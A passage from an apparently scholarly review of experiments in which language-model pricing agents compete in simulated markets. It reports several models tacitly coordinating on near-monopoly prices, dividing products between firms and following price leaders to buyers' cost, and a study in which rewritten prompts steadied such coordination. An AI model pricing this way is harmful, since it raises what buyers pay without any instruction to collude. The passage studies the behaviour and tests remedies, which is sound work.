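| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| People in Horstmann's price markets | 0.81 | 0.61 |

On average, the four models' collusion index fell by 0.29, about as much as in the pooled human experiments. The drops for individual models are less certain, because each three-seller figure averages six runs that varied widely. With one of the two sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Its drop from 0.98 is large enough to be convincing, but the drops for the other three could be partly due to chance. The index also cannot show whether the third seller brought prices down or pushed them too high.

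The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Qwen 2.5, had negative scores in markets of both sizes. Three of them scored closer to zero with a third seller, but this does not mean they coordinated better, because a seller that charges exactly its cost also scores closer to zero in the larger market (−0.93, compared with −1.95 in a market of two). Llama scored −2.20 with two sellers and −1.57 with three, so it must have sold below cost.

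The effect of a third seller depends on what kind of seller it is. To a market with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra added a program that drew a random price around 1.47 every round. Unlike a third copy, the program could not follow its rivals to a higher price. The models' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33 with the first wording and from 1.40 to 1.29 with the second. Both final averages were below the competitive price of about 1.38, so the models cut their prices further than they had any reason to.

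None of these experiments separates a model's response to its rivals from its response to being told how many there are. Keppo and colleagues included the number of sellers in the instructions, and a model could have learned from economics textbooks that more competitors mean lower prices. Repeating the experiment with the same sellers but a false number in the instructions would show how much of the effect comes from the market itself.

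### Unequal sellers that choose quantities

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested GPT-4 in quantity markets between August 2024 and March 2025. Each seller chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs, up to a limit. The price was a constant divided by total output, so joint profit rises as output shrinks towards zero, as in the Santa Cruz experiment with students. The market therefore has no monopoly benchmark, and results can be compared only with the competitive benchmark.

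Two identical copies of GPT-4 played nine runs of 300 rounds. In the last 50 rounds, average prices ranged from 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent above the competitive price, while investment stayed fairly close to the most profitable level. At a price 80 per cent higher, output was little more than half the competitive amount. The Santa Cruz pairs averaged 98 per cent of the competitive output over their first 400 rounds and needed several hundred more rounds to reduce output as far as the GPT-4 pairs that produced the least.

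The sellers in the five-seller market had different costs, which gave them competitive market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. Prices in its three runs averaged 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. In three further runs with six unequal sellers, prices were about 8 to 20 per cent above it. These smaller rises are in the direction the human results predict, but the larger markets also had greater inequality between sellers, so either or both differences could explain them.

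It is more surprising that prices stayed high at all, because human pairs with unequal costs fell back to roughly the one-round equilibrium when they could not talk. In GPT-4's five-seller markets, the four larger sellers produced less than their competitive output. The smallest produced more, and its profit was sometimes more than double the competitive amount.

That split resembles Mason's experiment, in which the low-cost seller held back and the high-cost one benefited. It also follows from the arithmetic. At the competitive benchmark, the smallest seller produces 50 units and the others together produce 950. If the others cut their total to 780, the smallest seller's most profitable output rises to about 126. Its extra output lowers the price only a little, so the larger sellers can tolerate it. The most profitable reply for the larger sellers would also have been to produce more, but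 they did not.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this restraint was deliberate. When GPT-4 faced a program that always produced the competitive amount, it found the most profitable response in all three runs. It also reached the competitive outcome against a program that kept adjusting to the latest market data. These checks show that GPT-4 could optimise against a predictable rival, but two copies that experiment at the same time face a harder problem, because each sees price changes it did not cause. Under the trial-and-error rule that Huck and colleagues analysed, sellers in that position drift towards high prices without intending to.

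The behaviour of the other sellers mattered. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest of the five sellers with a program that always chose the most profitable reply to the previous round, prices fell towards the competitive level. With the two largest replaced, prices came very close to that level, and the smallest seller no longer produced far more than its competitive amount, even though the three remaining copies of GPT-4 had the same instructions as before.

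## Markets that mix models from four developers

Lee asked how prices change when the sellers are language models from competing developers instead of copies of one model. The experiment is the most direct test so far of whether separately trained models coordinate on prices.

Lee used four cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. They filled the four seller positions in the logit market in 11 compositions. Four had copies of a single model, six had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds, for a total of 176,000 pricing decisions. The sellers could not exchange messages. They all received the same instructions, which gave the number of sellers but not the demand formula. Each saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profit,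 and a short plan and insight that it had written the round before.

The table covers the last 50 rounds of each run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The fourth column shows the average of the indices that the same models had in their single-model markets. A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds contained a price change by any seller.

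| Sellers | Collusion index | 95% interval | Average of single-model markets | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.87 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.45 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | −0.45 to 0.17 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
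| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT-5 nano | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.57 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT-5 nano | −0.04 | −0.41 to 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT-5 nano | −0.11 | −0.46 to 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | −0.29 to 0.28 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

### The four models on their own

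Horstmann's groups of four people had a collusion index of 0.39 in price markets. Four copies of Claude, or four of Gemini, scored about twice that. Prices in Claude's markets usually converged on a single value between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds and stayed there. Half of DeepSeek's markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

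Sixteen of Gemini's 20 runs came close to monopoly profit, but its average also includes four runs in which all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. At that price each seller earned only 0.03 a round, while a seller that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned 0.54. In their notes, the sellers nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

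GPT-5 nano's markets never settled. In 14 of 20 runs the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two it ended below cost. The model's plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. Such a rule brings prices together, but not at any particular level. If each of four sellers closes part of the gap to the average of the other three, the overall average doesn't change, and any small price increase or cut then shifts the whole market in the same direction.

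Buyers don't benefit from this kind of failure. Lee also measured consumer surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay, on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive one. The GPT-5 nano markets scored −0.11 and the Gemini markets −0.19, so buyers in both did worse than under a perfect cartel. Buyers did better in the Claude markets (0.21), although Claude had the highest collusion index of the four.

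Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model. Results from other games give this some support. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four frontier models, for example, each cooperated between 69 and 71.5 per cent of the time.

"Fixed" is too strong, though, because the scores depend on both the model and the instructions. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 in Lee's experiment, but three copies scored only 0.19 with Lee and Park's instructions. Lee's comparison between models is still sound, because all of them had the same instructions.

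### Does mixing lower prices?

The Q-learning programs lost most of their high prices when matched with programs trained in other pairs. Gemini and Claude, by contrast, scored higher together than either did alone. These two models could adapt to each other during the run, unlike the Q-learning programs in the strictest of those tests.

Across all compositions, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets. The difference is not statistically significant, and Lee concludes that mixing as such does not reduce collusion. But the confidence intervals are consistent with a true difference between about −0.23 and +0.05, so the data don't rule out a sizeable drop.

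The average also combines two groups whose results differed in opposite directions. The two-by-two mixtures without GPT-5 nano averaged 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the same models on their own. The mixtures that included GPT-5 nano averaged 0.07, compared with 0.22. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error, so even the direction of each is uncertain.

The results for individual mixtures are not much clearer. Lee's main test shuffles runs at random between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts to see how often chance alone would produce the observed difference. On that test, three of the seven mixing effects have p-values below 0.05: the rises for Gemini with Claude and Gemini with DeepSeek, and the fall for all four models together. None remains significant after correcting for the seven tests. On a second test, which compares only the rank order of the runs,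 the rise for Gemini with Claude and the fall for all four remain significant after correction.

The market with all four models is the strongest evidence that mixing can reduce collusion. The average was 0.40 in the single-model markets and only slightly lower, at 0.36, in the two-by-two markets, but it was 0.02 in the fully mixed one. These averages are directly comparable because each model fills a quarter of the seats overall in all three cases. Half of the fully mixed runs ended near the competitive price.

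This could come from mixing four different decision rules or from GPT-5 nano, which is present in every fully mixed run. The fully mixed market scored almost the same as the average two-by-two market that included GPT-5 nano (0.07). Lee didn't run a market of only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, which would separate the two explanations.

Whether a market settled depended almost entirely on whether it included GPT-5 nano. Without it, 52 of 60 single-model runs and 50 of 60 two-by-two runs settled, compared with 11 of 100 runs that included it. Lee describes the instability as contagious, but the measure cannot show that. GPT-5 nano changed its price in 23 per cent of rounds after round 30. Two sellers changing prices independently at that rate would produce about 20 rounds with a price change in the last 50, even if their partners never changed theirs. The markets that paired GPT-5 nano with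 Gemini and with Claude had 16 and 19 such rounds, respectively.

GPT-5 nano did affect its partners' prices, however. Claude charged 1.91 on average in its own markets and 1.50 alongside GPT-5 nano.

The hardware stores in Lee's example use a Google model and an OpenAI model. The corresponding composition, Gemini with GPT-5 nano, has the least reliable result. Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten on consecutive days, and this composition averaged 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. Either an overnight change to one of the models or chance could explain the difference.

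### Opening high and stopping early

Lee compared each model's opening price and its response to rivals to explain why some mixtures ended at higher prices than others. For each model, the table pools all the markets in which it appeared. A "new undercut" is a round in which a rival first moves at least one cent below the seller. The last column gives the share of the price gap with its cheapest rival that a seller closed in the next round. In cells with two figures, the first is for rounds 2–30 and the second is for rounds 31–200.

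| Model | Opening price | Rounds with a price change | Chance of cutting after a new undercut | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 (always) | 50% / 8% | 51% / 22% | 0.41 / 0.05 |
| Claude | 2.50 (always) | 27% / 3% | 54% / 18% | 0.12 / 0.02 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 (average) | 77% / 27% | 63% / 31% | 0.35 / 0.14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 (average) | 40% / 23% | 23% / 30% | 0.07 / 0.05 |

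Gemini and Claude sellers started above the monopoly price, lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then made almost no further cuts. A third of the Gemini sellers and two fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again. According to Lee, Gemini starts and stops at the highest prices, so a market that includes it settles at a higher price. DeepSeek charged 1.51 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers, 1.53 in markets with Claude and 1.79 in markets with Gemini.

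The opening price can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average but ended 0.40 lower in its own markets, because it kept answering small cuts with more cuts. GPT-5 nano ended highest despite opening lowest. The point at which a model stops cutting seems to matter at least as much as its opening price. Lee didn't vary the opening price, so nobody knows whether a Gemini seller made to open at 2.00 would still keep market prices up.

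### Threat or inertia?

In a four-seller market at the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If its rivals switch permanently to the competitive price in the next round, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, which leaves it behind by the third round. A credible threat of that response would therefore easily deter the cut. If the rivals never respond, the seller earns about 51 over 150 rounds at the lower price, compared with 30 at the monopoly price.

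The cut to 1.50 would be unprofitable only if all three rivals lowered their prices to about 1.70 and kept them there. The late responses in Lee's data were far weaker. A Gemini seller that closed 5 per cent of the gap would cut its price by less than three cents.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied running two-seller markets, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's next price with the price in the original. Even a seller that cares only about current profit lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times a rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. In Lee's market the equivalent figure is about 0.18, because each seller has three rivals and any one of them matters less. After round 30, all four models responded, on average, by less than a seller that cares only about current profit would.

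This result is not conclusive. Most of the late undercuts were probably tiny. A Claude seller cut its price after only 18 per cent of new undercuts but was within two cents of the rival after 59 per cent of them, so in many cases it had little to respond to. An effective threat would also deter undercutting and leave few cases to observe, and the average Claude seller faced only about one undercut after round 30. The models had reacted strongly in the first 30 rounds, and each may have expected its rivals to do so again.

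But a threat of matching can't easily explain the four Gemini runs that stayed at 3.00. If the other sellers had matched a cut to 2.05, every seller would have earned 0.20 instead of 0.03. Since the sellers kept an unprofitable price for nearly 200 rounds, it is less surprising that they also kept profitable ones. On balance, the evidence favours inertia over punishment as an explanation for how Gemini and Claude behaved.

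Tran and Yu show, using small models they trained themselves, that prices and profits alone could not have settled the matter. One version, trained against a rival that always copied its last price, learned to keep its own price high but did not react when a rival cut. Another, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match the cuts. When two copies of the same version competed, they charged about twice their cost, and profits were almost the same for both versions. A forced price cut of 10 per cent was profitable between copies of the first version. Between copies of the second it lost money, though only in four of nine training runs. Sellers can therefore keep prices high to avoid a response that none of them would carry out.

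In the ordinary models that Tran and Yu tested, too, punishing price cuts did not reliably go with high prices. Of the nine that set prices from instructions alone, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a rival, matching a 10 per cent price cut in full, but only two of its eight runs reached cartel-like prices. The models' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour, since several wrote about price wars but never started one. In Lee's data, too, "price war" appeared in 53 per cent of DeepSeek's notes and 4 per cent of Claude's, although Claude sustained much higher prices in its own markets. Neither study forced a price cut in a market that mixed models from different developers.

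### The seller with the highest price earns less

In each two-by-two market, Lee compared the profits of the two models.

| Market | Higher earner | Its price | Its collusion index | Lower earner | Its price | Its collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | Claude | 2.07 | 0.95 | Gemini | 2.09 | 0.88 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 1.79 | 0.87 | Gemini | 1.85 | 0.59 |
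| Claude and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 1.53 | 0.39 | Claude | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 nano | Gemini | 2.05 | 0.52 | GPT-5 nano | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Claude and GPT-5 nano | Claude | 1.50 | 0.25 | GPT-5 nano | 1.60 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek | 1.47 | 0.26 | GPT-5 nano | 1.63 | −0.48 |

DeepSeek consistently earns more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5 nano. Lee finds the same order in the fully mixed market, except that Claude (0.16) earned slightly more than DeepSeek (0.12). So of the three models that collude, Gemini does the most to raise the price but earns the least from it.

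This looks like price leadership, which human sellers with unequal costs did not reliably adopt. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues analysed a market in which a group of leading firms keeps the price up and a fringe of smaller firms takes that price as given. The fringe firms earn more per unit of size because they sell as much as they like while the leaders limit their sales. Leading can still be more profitable than a price war.

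The figures for Gemini and DeepSeek fit this description. DeepSeek's index rose from 0.24 in its own markets to 0.87 in mixed ones, while Gemini's fell from 0.72 to 0.59, which is still far above competitive profit. At the average prices in the table, a Gemini seller earns about 0.167 a round and a DeepSeek seller 0.197. If the Gemini sellers had matched DeepSeek's price of 1.79, they would have earned 0.178, provided that DeepSeek did not cut again. They may have forgone the extra 0.011 a round to avoid a series of further cuts, as a shrewd leader might, or they may simply have stopped adjusting their prices.

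The pattern arises partly because, in the logit market, the seller whose price is closer to 1.25 earns more in any given round. At these price levels, that is nearly always the cheaper seller. Lee acknowledges this and regards the persistence of the gap as the real finding. GPT-5 nano is a separate case, because its average price was only two cents above Gemini's, but its price was often too high just after a partner had cut and too low just after a partner had raised.

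The leader's role does not necessarily belong to one developer's model, either. In Keppo and colleagues' pairs, the larger of two related models seems to have set the price level. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same Gemini model compete in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer, and gave the copies different forms of input and output. One copy held a high price while the other priced just below it much of the time and took 66 to 71 per cent of the profit. These were single runs, and in other runs the roles reversed when the researchers hid a rival's prices or used another model with more reasoning.

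Price leadership matters for assigning blame because the firm that raised the price gained least. An authority that followed the profits would instead find a firm that only ever undercut.

### Cheap models, little reasoning, one prompt

Lee chose the cheapest model from each developer and set reasoning to the lowest level. Replies averaged 73 to 112 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), which left little room to calculate what a different price would earn. Longer reasoning might have shown that 3.00 was a bad price. It might also have shown that rivals don't respond to undercutting, in which case the high prices in the Gemini and Claude markets could collapse. Alternatively, a model that reasoned for longer might punish undercutting. The only model that did so in Tran and Yu's tests was reasoning at high effort, though a smaller OpenAI model at the same setting did not.

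All the markets used the same instructions and price range. The settled price depends partly on the models' opening prices, and Claude opens at the midpoint of the allowed range, so a different range could change the price levels and perhaps the order of the models. Lee also tested only markets of four sellers, so we can't tell from the results whether prices between different developers' models fall as sellers join. No market had three copies of one model and one of another, which would test whether a single Gemini seller can keep the price high.

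### Dividing products between two developers

A second experiment with models from different developers had them choose quantities instead of prices. The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Two firms each decide how much to make of two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1's unit costs are 40 for A and 50 for B, and firm 2's are the reverse. The market lasts 50 rounds, and the firms don't know when it will end.

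At the competitive benchmark, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell at 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, the price rises to 70, and its profit rises to 1,800. A firm that resumes making its rival's product for one round can earn an extra 200. The patience threshold is therefore 200/(2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36, which makes this division easier to sustain than the monopoly price in most of the markets above.

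Lin and colleagues found that copies of the same model often divided the products in this way without any messages and did not return to a product they had left. They infer that the firms understood returning would provoke retaliation. But inertia would produce the same behavior, as in Lee's markets, and nobody tested for retaliation by forcing a firm to return. In the six-model version of the experiment, the instructions also said that producing none of a product may be justified.

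In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran this market with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mainly studied how to prevent collusion, but they also ran all three same-model pairs and all three cross-developer pairs without restrictions, 15 times each. They graded each run for market division, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

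| Same-model pair | Average grade | Cross-developer pair | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Grok | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini and Grok | 3.13 |
| Gemini and Gemini | 2.80 | Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and cross-developer pairs 3.22. The difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that differences between models did not greatly influence collusion, which agrees with Lee's results from two-by-two markets.

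This is weaker evidence of coordination between separately trained models than it may seem. Each firm's costs favour a different product, so two firms that considered only their own costs would partly divide the market anyway. In Lee's market, by contrast, identical sellers compete for the same buyers.

The grades also measure how specialised the firms are rather than what buyers pay. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the original experiment often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe on their scale, even though it puts 85 units of each product on the market at a price of 57.50, almost 6 below the competitive benchmark. Lin and colleagues likewise report that many models divided the products but only a few limited output at buyers' expense. Models from different developers can evidently divide products as well as copies of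 one model can, but the grades don't show whether buyers paid more as a result.

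## Settings chosen at deployment: history, instructions and timing

A shop that installs a pricing assistant has to decide what information the assistant gets, how often it sets a price and what its instructions say. Lee gave every seller the same settings, so the differences between those markets came from the models. In their main experiments, Bichler and colleagues instead used one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the settings. Two copies of the model charged close to the monopoly price with one set-up and close to cost with another.

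### One model, two price levels

In their main market, sellers offer identical goods. Buyers want 1,000 units a round, buy from the cheapest seller and pay at most 0.36 per unit. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the sales. Most programs choose from 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart. If two sellers both charge 0.139, each earns 19.5 a round, and either could earn 26 by cutting its price to 0.126. If both charge 0.126, neither gains by undercutting, because each already earns 13 and would also earn 13 by taking every sale at 0.113. The competitive prices for two sellers are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, and the monopoly price is 0.36.

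In the first set-up, which closely follows Fish and colleagues, the model names one price every round after reading a full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. In the second, the model acts once every 25 rounds and gives each price on the list a probability, and a program draws a price from those probabilities each round. The model reads a summary that shows, for each price, how often it charged that price and how much it sold and earned on average, but it never sees its rival's prices. In a variant of the second set-up, the model acts every 50 rounds.

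| Both sellers use | Instructions | Runs | Average market price | Sellers' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, one price every round | Fish and colleagues' first wording | 5 of 300 rounds | 0.322 | 85% |
| Summary, probabilities every 25 rounds | Neutral | 10 of 2,000 rounds | 0.113 | 5% |
| Summary, probabilities every 50 rounds | Fish and colleagues' first wording | 10 of 2,000 rounds | 0.113 | 5% |

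The 25-round version's price is low partly because Bichler and colleagues picked that version from a set of candidates for qualities that included staying close to equilibrium against a copy of itself. The 50-round version is better evidence, because they picked it for high prices and profits from the candidates that had learned reasonably well, and it still ended at 0.113. They also gave it the same wording as the full-history sellers.

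### Why the summary sellers drift down

Suppose two summary sellers usually charge 0.204, which earns each of them 52 when they tie. Occasionally one draws 0.191 instead, makes every sale and earns 91. Its next summary shows 0.191 as the more profitable price, so it becomes more likely to charge that price. The other seller can no longer sell at 0.204, so it lowers its price too. The summary doesn't show that the profit at 0.191 will disappear once the rival reacts.

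Bichler and colleagues captured this behaviour with a simple rule that scores each price by

recent profit − 0.096 × (steps above the price charged most often),

where a profit of 1 is the full monopoly profit. They also fitted a penalty for prices that failed to sell, but it came out close to zero. Raising the price by one step adds at most 0.05 to profit, even if the seller keeps every customer, so the deduction outweighs the gain. The rule tries higher prices fairly often but seldom adopts one while its usual price still sells. When Bichler and colleagues put the rule in the model's place in 70 games held back from the fitting, its final price differed from the model's by 0.020 on average. Several simpler rules missed by 0.033 to 0.074.

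A full-history seller can see its rival's price next to its own and follow it. In one run, the opponent was a script that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without sales. The model matched the script's price from round 3. Because a tie counts as a sale, the script kept raising its price and the model followed, until both reached 0.36 in round 21. The full-history sellers also did not have to search for the monopoly price, because their instructions stated the price above which nobody would buy.

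### Which setting makes the difference

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues also used the two-seller logit market to test changes to the settings, separately and in combination. Each row of the table covers five runs.

| Change from the full-history set-up | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Model picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Model gives probabilities for the list | 1.07 |
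| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 |
| Summary instead of full history | 0.53 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden | 0.31 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, probabilities | 0.24 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, probabilities, one decision every 50 rounds | 0.14 |
| List of prices, history of only 5 rounds | 1.13 |
| Full history, probabilities, one decision every 50 rounds | 1.04 |

Asking the model for probabilities instead of a price makes no difference by itself. Prices fall when the model cannot see its rival's prices or gets a summary of past rounds. The summary has the more reliable effect, because the index fell in every run, whereas it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93 across the runs with hidden prices. Prices stay high when the model sees only five rounds of history, so the summary does not lower them merely by giving the model less to read. The summary in this test still included the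 rival's average price at each of the seller's own prices, but it left out the order of events, which a seller needs to tell whether a rival's cut came before or after its own.

The models' notes only partly support this reading. By a keyword count, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival when models had full histories and visible prices, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and hidden prices. When histories were summarised but prices stayed visible, the share was still 82 per cent, yet the price index nearly halved, so writing about a rival is evidently not enough to keep prices up.

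Slower decisions should in theory make coordination much harder, because a seller who undercuts a rival committed for 50 rounds keeps the gain for all 50. The patience threshold for two sellers in this market rises from 0.39 per round when they act every round to 0.39^(1/50), or about 0.98, when they act every 50 rounds. Yet prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model kept its full history and acted every 50 rounds. With summaries and hidden prices, the delay went with a drop from 0.24 to 0.14, which is small for five runs. These sellers had instructions to maximise long-run profit, so they may have been patient enough to pass even the higher threshold. They may also have stopped looking for better prices, since in the full-history runs with 50-round intervals they made the same choice in all of their last 50 decisions.

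The results for visible prices fit the human experiments, which suggested that seeing a rival's prices but not its profits helps pairs of sellers coordinate. Keppo and colleagues also found lower prices when they hid prices from only one of two language models. Information about each rival increased competition in the human quantity markets, but those markets had four sellers, who saw their rivals' profits as well as their choices. None of the human experiments described above tested summaries of this kind or varied how long a seller had to wait before responding.

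### When the sellers have different set-ups

Two shops are unlikely to choose identical settings, so Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that read the full history with a copy of the same model that read summaries. Both sellers acted every round. Each row of the table shows results from the last 100 rounds of a single 300-round run in the identical-goods market.

| Model | Summary seller's output | Does it see its rival's prices? | Average market price | Higher earner and its share of profit |
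|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Probabilities | Yes | 0.356 | Summary seller, 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Probabilities | No | 0.260 | Summary seller, 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One price | Yes | 0.279 | Summary seller, 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One price | No | 0.254 | Full-history seller, 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | One price | Yes | 0.360 | Equal |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | One price | Yes | 0.335 | Full-history seller, 96% |

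In the first run, prices were low and unstable for about 45 rounds. The full-history seller then settled at 0.36. The summary seller matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less in the other third, taking every sale in those rounds. The full-history seller still earned about a third of the monopoly profit, far more than it would have in a price war.

Hiding prices from the summary seller led to price cycles. That seller could no longer aim one step below its rival, but it learned from its own sales that fairly high prices still worked. It followed the full-history seller up, usually from below, until that seller briefly cut its price to win back customers and then returned to the top. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", because one seller keeps restoring a high price and the other profits by pricing below it. The average price fell by about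 a quarter but remained far above 0.126, so hiding prices from a seller may lower prices less when its rival's settings favour a high price.

The summary seller earned about 0.65 of the monopoly profit in the first run, while two full-history sellers averaged about 0.43 each. A seller facing a full-history rival might therefore gain by switching to summaries. If both sellers switched and also acted only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices could fall to 0.113. Bichler and colleagues never paired a full-history seller with one of those slower sellers, so the effect of only one seller making both changes is unknown.

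Markets with more sellers gave erratic results. Three three-seller markets that mixed full-history and summary sellers ended between 0.112 and 0.118. Three full-history sellers averaged 0.26, and four held 0.36 from round 74 onward. Adding a seller usually has the opposite effect, but these too were single runs. The best-replicated mixed pairing comes from the logit market, where six runs paired a full-history seller that named a price with one that gave probabilities. Their price indices were 0.91 and 0.93.

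### Standard learning algorithms in the same market

Ordinary pricing software can use a fixed formula, rather than a language model, to update its choices from past results. Bichler and colleagues tested seven such algorithms in all 28 possible pairs, including each algorithm paired with a copy of itself. They ran each pair ten times, for 10 million rounds per run. Prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of the pairs.

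The clearest exception was two copies of UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which averaged 0.343. UCB picks the price with the highest sum of two terms, its average profit so far and a bonus for having tried it rarely:

average profit + α × √(log t / n),

where t counts the rounds so far, n counts how often the seller has charged that price, and α sets the size of the bonus. The formula contains no randomness. If two copies start together and try the prices in the same order, they always tie. Each then observes a profit of 13 at 0.126 and 130 at 0.36, and concludes that the highest price is best. Neither finds out that charging 0.347 against a rival at 0.36 would earn 247.

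Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, had already found that high prices with UCB depended on all sellers using the same version. In their experiments, prices quickly became competitive when they combined UCB with a different algorithm, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. They also proved that, in the standard models they considered, including logit demand, prices end at or next to the competitive price for a broad class of algorithms that almost never choose a price whose average profit is clearly lower than another's. Mixing algorithms was not a complete remedy in the longer tests, where UCB paired with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, still averaged 0.166 after 10 million rounds.

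The algorithms also differ in whether they learn from prices they did not charge. With identical goods and known demand, a seller that sees its rival's price can calculate what it would have earned at every other price. Pairs in which both algorithms used this information became competitive within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from the prices they had charged took a median of about 640,000 rounds.

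This information also changed how the algorithms fared against a language model. In the logit market, the full-history seller had a price index of 0.57 against a regret-matching algorithm that learned only from its own profits, and 0.04 against a version that also evaluated forgone prices. The first figure averages only two runs and the second five, but the gap is large. Visible prices can thus lower or raise market prices, since an algorithm that evaluates every alternative uses them to find profitable cuts, whereas Gemini often used them to follow its rival's increases.

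### Prompts that a model rewrites

A firm might let software rewrite an assistant's instructions when profits are low. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested how this affects prices. Two copies of GPT-5.2 competed in four versions of a logit market for 30 rounds each. A language model then read both sellers' records from every market and revised a page of advice given to both. The model was not allowed to include specific prices or use the page as a secret channel. Tian repeated the process three times.

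The final advice was to price relative to the rival, stay clearly below the most expensive seller, avoid ties and give up on price increases after about two weak results. An earlier draft included an instruction to raise prices when the rival's drifted up. Tian reports that prices were steadier and profit was divided more evenly, and that the same pattern appeared in four new markets with different demand.

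The prompts made coordination more orderly, but it is less clear that they made it more costly for buyers, because total profit did not change significantly. The gap between sellers' profits and their own monopoly profits did shrink (p = 0.03, from a comparison of four markets before and after), but that can happen without any gain for the sellers as a group. If the monopoly profit is 10 each, a split of 12 and 4 misses by 8 in total and a split of 8 and 8 misses by 4, though both add up to 16.

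The study also didn't test new rivals, since both sellers always had the same advice. Two competing shops would get such advice only if one supplier read both shops' records, and that is much closer to a shared adviser than to two independent assistants. A seller advised to "stay below the leader" might just undercut a rival that didn't have the advice.

### Warnings and penalties

Garra tested three measures against high prices in the two-seller logit market, using copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and both prompt wordings from Fish and colleagues. The first added two sentences to the prompt saying that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second deducted money from sellers who overcharged, without telling them why their profits had dropped. The last was the random third seller described earlier. Each entry in the table is the average of seven runs.

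| Measure | Price, first wording | Price index | Price, second wording | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
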